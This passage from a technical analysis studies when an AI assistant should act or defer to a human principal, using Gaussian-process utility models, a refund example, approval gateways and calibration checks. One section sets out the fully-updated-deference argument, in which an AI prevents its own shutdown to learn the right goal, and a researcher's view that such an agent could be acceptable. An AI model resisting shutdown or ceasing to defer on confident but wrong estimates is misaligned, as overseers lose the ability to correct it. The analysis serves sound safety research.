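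Evidence also reduces how much a single refusal changes the agent's estimate. If the employee has never rated a refund with m = 0.5, a refusal moves the estimate to −0.38. After ten ratings, a refusal moves it only to 0.46, so an assistant free to ignore her would still issue the refund. In the off-switch game, the agent cannot ignore a refusal once it has asked. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) models a robot that can disobey. At each step, a human orders the robot to take an action, and the robot then chooses which action to take. One policy always follows the order, while another chooses the action that the robot estimates the human values most.

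### The objection from fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that uncertainty about human values cannot keep a capable agent under human control, because the agent can remove the uncertainty by learning. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, whose research centre develops assistance games.

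In the post's example, an AI thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off. The AI infers that blue paperclips were wrong, but it cannot tell which of the other two is right. If people would pursue something close enough to the right goal after the shutdown, letting them switch it off is better than guessing. But the AI could also prevent the shutdown, find out which goal is right and then pursue it, and it rates this as better than being switched off.

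Likewise, the assistant handling refunds defers to the employee because her answer contains information it lacks. If it can get that information another way, such as by studying her past decisions, it no longer needs to let her decide.

This does no harm if the assistant ends up with the right estimate. But suppose its description of a claim omits whether the customer is honest. A 10-euro refund is worth 2 to the employee if the customer is honest and −1 if not, and half the customers are honest. After ten ratings, five for honest customers and five for dishonest ones, the assistant's estimate is about 0.49 for every claim. It then calculates that asking would lose 0.11 per claim, so it issues all the refunds. Asking would actually gain 0.46 per claim, because the employee can see who is honest and would stop 92% of the dishonest claims. More ratings would not correct the mistake, because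 they would only make the assistant more certain of the average.

Russell has two relevant replies. The first is that an agent becomes certain of a badly wrong utility function only if its prior gave the true one a probability of zero. If the prior excludes the true function but includes one that differs from it by 0.1%, he expects people to get at least 99.9% of the achievable utility, probably far more than they would get without help.

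A Gaussian process partly meets Russell's condition. With a squared-exponential kernel, the prior gives some probability to curves arbitrarily close to any continuous function of the features, at least over a bounded range. But it gives none to a function that depends on a feature the model leaves out, such as honesty in the example, and the resulting error is much larger than 0.1%.

Russell also replies that the agent should announce whatever it plans to do, including a plan to keep observing, unless it is already certain what the human will decide. In that case it is indifferent between announcing the plan and acting. This holds for a principal who makes no errors and loses nothing by being interrupted. With σ = 0.5, the assistant prefers to act long before it is certain. Yudkowsky's account is closer to the formula here. He says an agent stops investigating when "information value has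 dropped below cost of information", and that it can foresee this point and protect itself in advance.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct. The missing-feature example shows that a Gaussian-process agent can end up with a wrong model, and that its own calculation then gives it no reason to ask for a correction. Whether people can still correct it depends on something outside the formula, such as a switch that works without the agent's consent.

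michaelcohen (2023), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that uncertainty is the wrong quantity to look at. Since an agent that expects to learn nothing more simply acts on its average estimate, what makes it cautious is the information it expects to gain. He measures this by the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence of its future beliefs from its present ones.

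For a normal belief, the expected information from one more rating is ½ log(1 + s²/η²). In the refund example, this is 0.80 before any ratings, 0.29 after one and 0.05 after ten. But a rating can be informative and still barely improve the decision. A second rating of A would provide 0.29 of information in expectation, but it would rarely change what the assistant does because m is already 0.80. The expected improvement in the decision is only 0.0003.

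In a comment on the post, the researcher Rohin Shah says he does not find fully updated deference very compelling. His own objections are that it is hard to construct a prior guaranteed to include the truth and to choose the right likelihood for turning human behaviour into evidence. If someone solved both problems, he would accept an agent that prevents its own shutdown, because it would be "aligned but not corrigible" (a corrigible agent lets people stop or correct it).

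Yudkowsky's and Shah's positions are therefore closer than they seem. Both accept that learning removes the reason to defer, and both doubt that anyone can yet specify a prior and a likelihood good enough to make it safe for the agent to stop deferring. So with a Gaussian-process agent, deference protects the principal mainly while the agent is learning, and the model has to be right by the time deference fades.

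A builder can keep deference from fading completely by assuming that the principal's preferences change. Under Ou's time factor, exp(−Δ/λ), old answers gradually count for less. Even if the assistant knew exactly what a refund was worth to the employee at a time λ/10 ago, s² would now be 0.18, nearly as high as after a single rating. With σ = 0.5 and free questions, it would ask whenever |m| is below 0.21. But the employee then has to keep answering questions about familiar refunds for as long as the assistant works for her, even when her preferences have not changed.

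### What an answer is worth for later choices

Because the value of deferring leaves out what an answer reveals about later claims, an agent that looks only one step ahead undervalues asking.

Take B again, with σ = 0.5 and a cost of 0.1. The gain on this claim is 0.073, so the assistant issues the refund without asking. Now suppose another 15-euro claim will arrive on Saturday, when nobody can answer. Asking today has these consequences:

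1. With probability 0.67 the employee approves. The estimate for a 15-euro refund rises from 0.49 to 0.83, and on Saturday the assistant issues the refund, as it would have done anyway.
2. With probability 0.33 she refuses. The estimate falls to −0.22, and on Saturday the assistant leaves the claim open.

The second case saves an expected 0.22 on Saturday, so the answer is worth 0.33 × 0.22 = 0.073 for that claim, the same as for today's. The total gain of 0.146 is more than the cost of asking, so the assistant should ask.

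An answer about one refund can be worth more for a different refund than for the one the assistant asked about. If Saturday's claim is for 20 euros, the assistant's estimate for it is only 0.11, because the employee's rating of A is weak evidence about a much larger refund. An approval of B would raise this estimate to 0.37, and a refusal would lower it to −0.43. The answer about B is worth 0.143 for the 20-euro claim, about twice its value for B.

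For A, looking ahead does not help in the same way. A refusal would lower the estimate only from 0.80 to 0.44, so the assistant would still issue the next 10-euro refund. It would have given up a probably good refund today for an answer that does not change its next decision.

The assistant can also ask for a rating instead of an approval. If it then acts on its updated estimate, a rating of B is worth 0.108 for the current claim, compared with 0.073 for an approval, because the employee's ratings are less noisy than her choices and convey how good the refund is. The rating's value slightly exceeds the 0.1 subtracted for each question, so it is worth asking for even if no more claims are coming. The advantage may disappear if thinking of a number takes her longer than saying yes or no.

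These calculations assume that the assistant knows which claims will arrive and that it cannot ask again. Without these assumptions, it would have to consider every sequence of claims, questions and answers. The number of sequences grows exponentially, so builders need approximations. Benavoli and colleagues similarly point out that an uncertain agent generally cannot find the best act to propose in a single round of their game. It needs repeated rounds and a rule that balances learning about the principal against proposing the act that currently looks best.

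### Confidence bounds and approval thresholds

A simpler and more cautious rule is to act only if a lower confidence bound on the advantage is positive. With the bound m − 1.64s, the agent acts only when it assigns at least 95% probability to the act being an improvement. It keeps the status quo when m + 1.64s is negative, and asks otherwise. The lower bound is 0.06 for A, so the assistant issues the refund, and −0.90 for B, so it asks.

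Once the agent has m and s, the rule needs no estimate of the choice noise σ, which is useful if the builder does not trust that estimate. But the rule does not account for how much is at stake. An act with m = 0.1 and s = 0.1 and one with m = 10 and s = 10 both have an 84% chance of being improvements, so the agent asks about both. If the principal never errs, the gain from asking is 0.008 for the first act and 0.83 for the second.

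Deference also fades under this rule, but more slowly. The bound depends on s, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of ratings, whereas the range of means at which an expected-utility agent asks shrinks roughly as one over the number of ratings. After ten ratings in the earlier example, the cautious agent still asks whenever |m| is below 0.26, while the expected-utility agent asks only when it is below 0.03. Much of this extra asking lowers expected utility if the principal's errors are as large as σ implies, but it may be worthwhile if the builder has overestimated those errors.

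Ou's gateway instead uses thresholds on the predicted probability of approval. The table compares the three rules with σ² = 0.5, no cost for asking, and approval thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9.

| Posterior | Approval probability | Highest expected payoff | Lower confidence bound | Approval thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2, s² = 4 | 0.81 | ask | ask | ask |
| m = 0.894, s² = 0 | 0.81 | act | act | ask |
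| m = 0.2, s² = 0.04 | 0.58 | act | ask | ask |

In the first row, deferring is worth 2.11 and acting is worth 2. In the second, deferring is worth 0.73 and acting is worth 0.89. Lowering the upper threshold to 0.8 does not help, because the approval probability is the same in both rows and the gateway stops asking in both, including the one where it has something to learn.

In the third row, the stakes are small and the agent has little uncertainty left. Both simpler rules still send the act to the principal, although acting is worth 0.20 and deferring only 0.13. The approval rule never stops asking about such acts. Even if the gateway had no uncertainty left about an act exactly as good as the status quo, it would still predict approval with probability 0.5. The principal's answer would then have no value, although Ou describes the band between the thresholds as where a question has the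 most expected value.

Approval thresholds still suit organisations that want an agent to do only what its supervisor would authorise, whether or not her decisions maximise her utility. The gateway then has to predict her decisions, so the probability of approval is the right quantity to use.

### A simulated gateway

Ou tested the gateway on a simulated supervisor. The simulated agent had 18 tools, which differed in how reversible, sensitive and far-reaching their effects were and in whether their arguments were destructive. It used them in 7 kinds of task, on resources in 8 tiers of sensitivity.

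The supervisor's tolerance combined a fixed judgement of each action with trust that grew over time and then levelled off. Her trust changed abruptly at decision 750. While her trust was low, she also vetoed calls that were both irreversible and sensitive. The gateway received the risk attributes of each call but had to infer the veto and the changes in trust from her answers.

Each of the 6 runs used a different random seed and contained 1,500 decisions. The gateway made every prediction before it received the supervisor's answer. During the first 560 decisions, the gateway only learned. During the next 490, the validation phase, Ou tuned the two thresholds once, subject to a cap on false allows (calls the gateway runs when it should not). During the last 450, the test phase, the thresholds stayed fixed while the gateway kept learning. The baseline model learned about each tool separately.

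| | Gateway, validation | Baseline, validation | Gateway, test | Baseline, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls decided without asking | 68% | 100% | 64% | 93% |
| Accuracy on those calls | 97.3% | 68.8% | 99.7% | 70.5% |
| False-allow rate | 2.4% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The test results are better evidence than the validation results because they were not used for tuning. The gateway also did slightly better on the test set, although it asked more often. Its large lead in accuracy over the baseline suggests that sharing evidence between similar calls helps. But the baseline decided nearly every call itself, including the hard ones that the gateway passed to the supervisor, so the two accuracies are measured on different sets of calls.

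The figures barely support Ou's further claim that the gateway is safer than the baseline. Their false-allow rates in validation differ by 0.3 percentage points, while each varied by almost 2 points between runs. The baseline allowed so few bad calls that most of its mistakes must have been blocks on acceptable ones, so the gateway's clear advantage was in usefulness.

A separate test measured how well the gateway generalised to writing a file to a test directory, a call it had never asked about. It made the right decision 98.7% of the time, against 66.7% for the baseline. The baseline figure is a very rough estimate, because its standard deviation of 47.1 points is what four runs that were always right and two that were always wrong would give.

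Over the validation and test phases, the gateway asked the supervisor 508 times, compared with 940 if it had asked about every call. Ou reports this as a 1.8-fold reduction in interruptions. The shares in the table imply only about 315 questions, and Ou does not explain the difference. By either count, the gateway asked more often than intended. It was meant to approve 85–90% of calls itself and ask the supervisor about the other 10–15%, but it asked the supervisor about 32% of calls in validation and 36% in the test.

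The gateway's underconfidence may be part of the reason. It was worst for calls unlike those in its data. In validation, the gateway's calibration error, an average gap between predicted and true approval probabilities, was 0.19. If a call has a true approval probability of 0.95 and the gateway predicts 0.76, the call falls below an upper threshold of 0.9, and the gateway asks the supervisor an unnecessary question.

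In the simulation, the gateway learned no more from questions inside the band between the thresholds than from questions chosen at random. With the same number of questions, it told acceptable calls from unacceptable ones with 76.5% accuracy when it asked inside the band and 78.4% when it asked at random. A further comparison over 5 runs had the same result, both with the abrupt change in trust (75.8% against 76.2%) and without any change (80.6% against 83.9%). Ou notes that the differences are small and noisy, but asking inside the band never gave higher accuracy.

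Ou's explanation is that the gateway stops asking about a kind of call once its estimate is confident, so the estimate is never refreshed. If the supervisor's tolerance then changes, the estimate stays out of date. The time factor gives old evidence less weight but does not by itself produce new questions. An agent with a wrong but confident estimate has the same problem, as in the example of the dishonest customers. Ou proposes choosing questions by the information they are expected to provide, with a term for the age of the evidence. A builder could also send the supervisor a small random share of the calls the gateway would otherwise decide alone. She would spend some time on mostly routine calls, but her answers can reveal mistakes in cases the gateway would not have asked about.

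## Checking whether the uncertainty is calibrated

The rules for acting and deferring use the posterior variance s² as if it were correct. The assistant issues refunds it should have asked about if s² is too small, and asks questions that are not worth the employee's time if s² is too large. s² is usually checked with *credible intervals*, ranges that hold a stated share of the posterior probability. The assistant's 95% intervals are calibrated if they contain the true value 95% of the time.

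An assistant could be calibrated and still be useless, for example by ignoring every rating and reporting the prior's interval for each refund. In *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023) therefore look for calibrated intervals that are also sharp, meaning as narrow as possible.

### Calibrated on average

Suppose the employee's utility function is a random draw from the prior, her errors follow the noise model, and the assistant computes the posterior exactly. Given any data D, the interval C(D) then contains the true advantage U with probability 0.95, because the assistant chose it to have that probability. Averaging over the data gives

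P(U ∈ C(D)) = E[P(U ∈ C(D) | D)] = 0.95

*Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2015) likewise describes credible sets as having the correct coverage on average. The average is over utility functions drawn from the prior, as if the shop hired a new employee for every test. The simulation by Benavoli and colleagues comes close to this, since it drew 1,000 utility functions from Gaussian processes. But a real assistant works for one employee, whose utility function stays the same across tests.

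For a fixed employee, coverage depends on what her utility is. After a single rating y of refund A, the assistant's interval is 0.8y ± 0.88. The factor of 0.8 pulls the estimate towards zero, which helps if the true advantage is small and does harm if it is large:

| True advantage of A | Chance that the 95% interval contains it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 4 | 58% |

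These chances average exactly 95% when weighted by the prior, because the prior makes an advantage of 4 very rare. If this employee has an advantage of 4, the chance for that value applies to her, not the 95% average.

More ratings of A would correct the problem for A but not for B. If A is worth 1 to an employee and B is worth −2, the interval for B after one rating of A contains −2 less than once in a thousand times. With unlimited ratings of A, the interval for B would run from −0.95 to 2.16, which excludes −2.

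### Functions that defeat any amount of data

*Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets* (Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2013) shows that ratings of many different refunds may not solve this, at least if the agent also learns the smoothness of the function from the data. In its model, the unknown function is a sum of waves of increasing frequency, and the agent observes the size θᵢ of each wave with some noise. As the noise falls, the agent can make out more of the waves, but at any noise level the finest ones remain hidden. The agent chooses the smoothness of its prior by maximum marginal likelihood.

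One can construct a fixed function with long gaps in which all the waves have size zero. If the waves the agent can detect stop at the end of a gap, the agent concludes that the function is smoother than it is, and its credible set is too small. Along a sequence of ever lower noise levels, the probability that the credible set contains the true function tends to zero.

This is partly a limit on statistics in general. Szabó and colleagues cite a result by Low (1997) that no method can usually guarantee coverage at every level of smoothness and also keep its sets as small as each level allows. The agent has to assume something about the part of the function it cannot see. Their assumption, the *polished tail* condition, is that for some constants L₀ and ρ and every N beyond some point,

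Σ θᵢ² (over all i ≥ N) ≤ L₀ · Σ θᵢ² (over i from N to ρN)

For any frequency, the total strength of all the waves above it must not be much greater than that of the block of waves just above it. If the function meets this condition and the agent enlarges its credible sets by a large enough constant, the chance that they contain the function tends to 1.

Szabó and colleagues also prove that almost every function drawn from one of their priors has a polished tail. Anyone who believes the prior should therefore accept the polished-tail condition, but it remains an assumption about the employee. The theorems concern direct noisy measurements of a function, so they do not automatically apply to comparisons and approvals.

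### Wrong settings and refund B

A wrong kernel variance or length-scale miscalibrates the uncertainty even when the rest of the model is right. Suppose utilities follow the prior with v = 1 and a length-scale of 5 euros, but the builder chose other values. The employee has rated A once, with r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 as before. The table shows coverage averaged over employees and ratings, and the payoffs the assistant computes after her rating of 1.

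| Builder's setting | Coverage for A | Coverage for B | Acting on B | Deferring on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 95% | 0.485 | 0.558 |
| v = 0.25 | 78% | 69% | 0.303 | 0.285 |
| ℓ = 15 euros | 95% | 76% | 0.757 | 0.697 |
| v = 4 | 96% | over 99.9% | 0.571 | 0.919 |

Cutting v from 1 to 0.25 reverses the decision on B. The mean falls from 0.49 to 0.30 and the variance from 0.71 to 0.20, so the assistant's own uncertainty makes up 29% of τ², down from 59%. The assistant now issues the refund without asking, which lowers the employee's expected utility by 0.073 each time the situation arises.

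The overlong length-scale also makes the assistant act on B, because the rating of A then counts as strong evidence about B. The interval for A is still correct, since the only rating is of A. A builder who tested the model only on 10-euro refunds would find nothing wrong.

With v = 4, the assistant correctly defers on B, but it values the answer at 0.35 when it is worth only 0.073. If asking reduces utility by 0.1, the assistant still asks when it should issue the refund. Inflating the posterior variance directly can cause the same mistake on A. If the assistant doubles A's standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.89, it values deferring at 0.83, more than the 0.80 from acting, although deferring is really worth only 0.72.

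Underestimating v seems to be the worse mistake here. If the correct value were 0.25 and the builder had chosen 1, the assistant would ask about B when it should act, and the loss would be only 0.018 plus the employee's time.

### Kernels that are too smooth

A kernel smoother than the employee's utility makes the intervals too narrow, because the assistant rules out sharp changes between the refunds it has seen. In *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*, Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011) found that priors smoother than the truth lead to zero coverage, while rougher priors give coverage that tends to 100%. *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018) reports the same pattern for a related problem and calls the coverage of the smoother priors "disastrous".

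The squared-exponential kernel is the most common and one of the smoothest. Hadji and Szabó (2019) study it with a length-scale fitted by maximum marginal likelihood in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*. They prove that, in a closely related model, coverage tends to zero for a large class of functions with limited smoothness. Coverage is adequate for analytic functions, which have derivatives of every order and a convergent power series, if the agent enlarges its credible sets by a constant factor.

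They also simulated ordinary regression, which corresponds to learning from ratings. They repeated the experiment 100 times and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true function at three points, including the function's maximum. The table gives the results for 1,000 data points, along with two corrections they tried.

| Method | At the maximum | At x = 0.25 | At x = 0.75 | Average width |
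|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted length-scale | 0% | 57% | 97% | 0.18 |
| Intervals widened by log n | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Length-scale shortened using log n | 50% | 97% | 98% | 0.43 |

The standard method's coverage at x = 0.25 was 84% with 100 data points and got worse with more data. With yes-or-no data, which resemble approvals, the interval at the maximum contained the true value 29% of the time with 100 data points and 12% with 500. The intervals at the other two points contained the true value 85–92% of the time.

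An overly smooth model flattens peaks, so its estimates can be wrong near the maximum. Errors there matter most for an agent that proposes acts, because its search for the act with the highest utility will tend to end near the maximum. An assistant that issues refunds could have good coverage averaged over all refunds and still be badly wrong about the ones it rates highest.

The builder also cannot choose the kernel by its prediction errors alone. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) compared kernels on a simple polynomial system. The squared-exponential family predicted better than Matérn-5/2, but its intervals contained only about 34% of the test values, compared with 74.5% for Matérn-5/2.

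### Settings fitted to few answers

After a few answers, the fitted settings may be little better than guesses, yet the posterior is computed as if they were known. In the extreme case of two noiseless ratings of +1, the fitted length-scale was infinite. The assistant would then issue a 2,000-euro refund without asking, because its estimate would be 1 with variance 0.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) explain in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* why the danger persists in less extreme cases. With little data, a short and a long length-scale can both fit well, so the likelihood has no clear peak. If its maximum lies at a long length-scale, the variance grows too slowly away from the data.

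If a normal prediction is calibrated, about 16% of test values should fall more than √2 posterior standard deviations from the predicted mean. With fitted settings and 50 training points on Boston house prices, 41% did. On the Sarcos robot-arm data with 850 points, 98% did. Noise accounts for some of these misses, because the test values contain measurement noise and the standard deviation used here leaves it out.

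### Ratings that share an error, and preferences that change

The formula for the posterior assumes that the ratings have independent errors. Suppose the employee rates A ten times in one sitting, and half of the error variance comes from her mood, which shifts all ten ratings equally. The assistant computes a posterior variance of 0.02, but the actual error variance of its estimate is about 0.13. Its 95% intervals therefore contain the true value only 60% of the time. More ratings in the same sitting lower that percentage further, because they reduce the computed variance without reducing the shared error.

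Bias lowers coverage even further. If the employee adds 0.5 to every rating out of politeness, ten ratings with otherwise independent errors give coverage of only 12%. The assistant overrates the refund and is too sure of its estimate, and both errors make it more likely to act. If errors instead cancel out between ratings, an assistant that assumes they are independent overstates its uncertainty.

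Changing preferences also make old intervals too narrow. Suppose the correlation between A's utility at the time of the ten ratings and its utility today is 0.8. Under Ou's time factor, the correlation falls to this level after a time of 0.22λ. An assistant that ignores the change still states a variance of 0.02, and its intervals contain today's utility 37% of the time.

Approximating the posterior can make the variance too small or too large. After an approval, the variational method understated the variance by a third. *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (2026) deals with an approximation that overstates it. To save computing time, a product-of-experts model splits the data, trains a separate Gaussian process on each part and combines their predictions. Each process has only part of the data, so the combined variance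 is too large. The paper's correction improves calibration overall, though not at every probability level.

### Testing ratings the model has not seen

To test the intervals, the builder can hold back some ratings, compute the posterior from the rest, and count how many of the held-back ratings fall within m ± 1.96√(s² + r). The formula includes the rating-noise variance r because a rating contains the employee's error as well as her utility.

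The noise makes the test less sensitive to mistakes in s². For A, s² is 0.20 and r is 0.25. If the correct s² were 0.40, the share of ratings inside the interval would fall only from 95% to 90%. With 20 held-back ratings, the share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the builder could easily miss the problem.

Standardised residuals use more of the information in each rating. To compute one, the builder divides the difference between the rating and its prediction by √(s² + r). Over many ratings, these residuals should have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the true value of v is 1 but the builder set it to 0.25, the residuals for ratings of B have standard deviation 1.48. A mean far from 0 suggests that the model's predictions are systematically too high or too low for the acts tested.

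Residuals for similar acts should be similar. Suppose the model predicts a correlation of 0.9 between the ratings of two refunds, and their standardised residuals are +1.5 and −1.5. Neither is unusual by itself, but together they are almost impossible under the model. The builder can measure this with (y − m)ᵀC⁻¹(y − m), where y is the vector of held-back ratings, m is their predicted mean and C is their predicted covariance matrix. For two ratings this quantity should average 2. It is 2.4 if both residuals are +1.5, but 45 if they have opposite signs. A value that high suggests that the length-scale is too long.

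Graziani and Ngom (2025), in *Kernel Model Validation*, likewise base a formal test of the kernel on the joint normality of the predictions. Their motivation is that poorly calibrated predictions degrade the convergence of an optimisation algorithm that relies on them.

The builder cannot use held-back ratings to detect an error that also affects the training data. If the employee inflates all her ratings out of politeness, the model's inflated estimates will tend to match the held-back ratings. The builder can detect the effect of her mood on a particular day only by holding back whole days of ratings rather than random ones.

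### Testing predicted choices

For approvals, the builder can draw a reliability curve. She groups the claims by predicted probability of approval and plots the share the employee approved in each group. If the employee approves 90% of the claims to which the assistant gave about a 75% chance of approval, the assistant is underconfident in that range, as Ou's gateway was.

An assistant can have a perfect reliability curve and still fail to distinguish between sources of uncertainty. In the earlier comparison of rules, the cases (m = 2, s² = 4) and (m = 0.894, s² = 0) both had an approval probability of 0.81, but the assistant should ask only in the first case.

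The builder can tell the two cases apart by having the employee decide the same claim twice, just as repeated ratings reveal the rating noise. In the first case, her answers mostly reflect a utility that the assistant does not know, so a second approval should follow a first about 92% of the time. In the second case, her answers differ only because of her errors, so the probability of a second approval stays at 81% after a first.

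### Testing the acts that the agent would choose

A random sample of past claims consists mostly of small, familiar refunds, so the builder should also hold back whole regions, such as every refund above 40 euros, and check how well a model trained on the smaller ones predicts them. This tests the length-scale and the prior mean.

The acts that the agent selects need a separate test, because it tends to select acts whose value it has overestimated. Suppose the employee has rated 100 unrelated kinds of compensation once each. Their true advantages have mean 0 and variance 1, and so do her errors. If the assistant's prior is so vague that it takes every rating at face value, its 95% interval is the rating ± 1.96. This interval contains the truth for 95% of the 100 kinds, but only about 60% of the time for the highest-rated kind. The highest rating usually includes a positive error, and the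 assistant would propose that kind of compensation first.

If the prior is correct, the assistant's intervals are calibrated even when it selects the highest-rated kind of act. The assistant halves each rating, and the posterior already accounts for how high the rating was. Poor coverage among selected acts is therefore a sign that the model is wrong, even if overall coverage is good.

The builder can also test directly whether the agent's uncertainty helps it decide when to ask, by comparing its questions with the same number chosen at random. *System Switch* (2026) makes this comparison for fast decision models that pass their least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model rather than to a person.

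For one fast model, a correct decision had higher confidence than a wrong one 89% of the time. Deferring its least confident 30% of decisions gave accuracy 15 percentage points higher than deferring a random 30%. For another model, correct decisions had higher confidence than wrong ones 61% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance, and choosing which decisions to defer by confidence was no better than choosing them at random.

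A third model's confidence was informative, but the model was already right 86% of the time, compared with 69% for the reasoning model. Deferring half of its decisions lowered accuracy to 83%. Good uncertainty estimates do not make it worthwhile to defer to someone who errs more often than the agent.

### Why choices cannot check the scale

An assistant can learn from choices only how large the utilities are relative to the choice noise. Suppose one assistant puts the advantage of B between −1.2 and 2.1, while another, whose prior standard deviation and choice noise are both ten times as large, puts it between −12 and 21. Their reliability curves are identical, so we can't tell from choices alone which interval is right.

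Her choices can still test an interval measured in units of σ if the probit model of her errors is correct. They are also enough to decide whether to act or ask when asking doesn't reduce utility. But if each question reduces utility by a fixed 0.1, the first assistant computes a gain of only 0.073 from asking about B, so it issues the refund, while the second computes a gain of 0.73 and asks.

To check the scale, the builder needs some ratings or money equivalents from the employee, in the same units as the cost of asking.

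### Widening the uncertainty

The simplest remedy is to choose a rougher kernel or a shorter length-scale, which makes any error more likely to be on the cautious side but leads the agent to ask more questions. *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) instead estimates a correction to the variance from the data, but this correction also makes the variance too large when the original kernel was right.

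Averaging over settings of v and ℓ accounts for the uncertainty about them. The assistant is then calibrated on average if the true settings are drawn from the builder's prior. Calibration is still not guaranteed for a particular employee, and the improvement can be small. In the 2021 tests by Capone and colleagues, averaging lowered the share of test values outside the bounds from 41% to 36% for 50 house prices, and from 98% to 76% for the robot arm.

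The same paper proposes a stricter remedy. The agent finds a range of length-scales that contains the true one with high probability, and uses the shortest, which gives the largest variance. With one feature, the error in the estimate is then at most

γ(√β + 2‖y‖/η) · s′(x)

Here s′(x) is the posterior standard deviation under the shortest length-scale, γ² is the ratio of the longest length-scale to the shortest, and √β is the number of standard deviations that would be enough if the settings were known. ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of squared ratings, and η is the standard deviation of the rating noise. The second term in the brackets allows for error in the estimate due to the length-scale. If the range of length-scales has probability 0.95 and √β also gives 0.95, the bound holds for all acts at once with probability at least 0.95² ≈ 0.90.

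The guarantee is too loose to help with B. If the length-scale is between 5 and 15 euros, γ is 1.73. One rating of 1 with η = 0.5 makes the second term 4, and √β = 2.24 is enough to cover both refunds. The bound is then ±9.1, compared with ±1.96 for the prior's 95% interval, so an assistant that acted only when the lower bound was positive would ask about everything.

Capone and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical factor is impractically large and use √2 in their experiments. With this factor, 19% of the house prices and 8% of the robot-arm values fell outside the bounds. These results are much better than those of the other methods, but the theorem does not guarantee them. The theorem also assumes that the function is a draw from a Gaussian process, so it has the same weakness as the favourable case.

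### Recalibrating on held-back answers

Recalibration uses held-back data to correct the intervals. If the standardised residuals have a standard deviation of 1.48, the builder can multiply the predicted standard deviation of each rating by 1.48. For B under v = 0.25, subtracting the rating noise then leaves s² = 0.75. Deferring is now worth 0.44 and acting 0.30, so the assistant asks again. Its estimate of 0.30 is still too low, because recalibration changes only the spread.

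Multiplying every standard deviation by the same number can leave some intervals too wide and others too narrow. The 2023 method by Capone and colleagues therefore fits a second Gaussian process, with its own length-scales, only for the intervals. It chooses the settings that put the ends of the intervals as close to the estimates as possible while keeping the intended share of held-back values below each end.

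They tested the method on seven datasets, with 100 repetitions each. On Boston house prices, the uncorrected model's 95% intervals had an average width of 7.4. Rescaling reduced the width to 1.4. The new method reduced it to 0.76, with almost the same calibration error as rescaling. The uncorrected intervals were far too wide, whereas the 2021 paper found bounds that were too narrow on the same data. The two tests used different bounds and treated noise differently, so a builder cannot tell from such results whether her own model's intervals will be too wide or too narrow.

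The method guarantees that each quantile is correct to within 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of held-back values. With 19 values, a stated 95% could be anything from 90% to 100%, and with 99 it is correct to within 1 percentage point. The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, so it holds even if the Gaussian process is badly wrong.

*Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) changes the posterior itself, aiming to give good predictive uncertainty even when the kernel or noise model is wrong. The paper reports better calibration than standard methods on synthetic and real data.

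### Conformal prediction and its limits

*Conformal prediction* gets its guarantee by counting. Suppose the builder holds back 19 rated claims and records the largest gap between a rating and the assistant's estimate. If the next claim is drawn in the same way as those 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest gap. The next rating therefore has at least a 19/20, or 95%, chance of falling within the recorded gap of the assistant's estimate, whatever the employee's utility function. The posterior could not give this guarantee for a fixed principal.

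The guarantee applies to her next rating, however, not to her utility. If she politely adds 0.5 to every rating, the guarantee still holds, but the assistant is just as wrong about what she wants. An interval also does not provide the mean and variance needed to compute the value of deferring. It better suits the rule that the assistant acts only if a lower confidence bound is positive.

The 95% is an average over claims. If 5% of the shop's claims are for large amounts, the intervals could contain every rating of a small refund and miss every rating of a large one. The builder can hold back a separate set of large claims, but collecting 19 of them may take a long time.

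Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee fails when the assistant picks the claims. In the example with 100 kinds of compensation, it would not have prevented coverage from falling from 95% overall to 60% for the kind with the highest rating. To get intervals that hold for the refunds the assistant issues on its own, the builder needs to have the employee rate a random sample of those refunds, and start a new sample when her preferences or the assistant's rule for acting changes.

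## Applying the model to robots and language models

So far the acts have been refunds that differ mainly in their amount, and the employee has rated only a few. The formulas for the posterior and the value of deferring stay the same when a robot chooses between movements or a language model chooses between texts. But there may be too many ratings to compute the posterior exactly, and the builder has to decide what makes two movements or two texts similar.

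### Too many answers for the exact formulas

Computing time grows cubically, which is no obstacle with the 1,000 decisions or fewer that Ou expects in a typical project. But *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for language models, uses a dataset with about 62,000 comparisons. Each comparison has two texts, so if no text appears twice, the agent has to invert a matrix with 124,000 rows. The matrix fills 123 gigabytes, and inverting it takes about 1.9 million times as long as inverting one with 1,000 rows.

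*Inducing points* reduce the computation. The builder picks M representative acts, and the agent learns their utilities and infers the rest from them. For N acts, the computing time then grows with NM² instead of N³. With 500 inducing points and 124,000 texts, this is about 60,000 times less computation.

Whether the variance is right depends on what the agent assumes about all the other acts. The cheapest assumption is that the inducing points determine every other utility exactly. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, make this assumption. Suppose refund A is the only inducing point and the employee has rated it at 1, with the same settings as before:

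| Refund | Exact variance | Variance if A determines the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 euros (A) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
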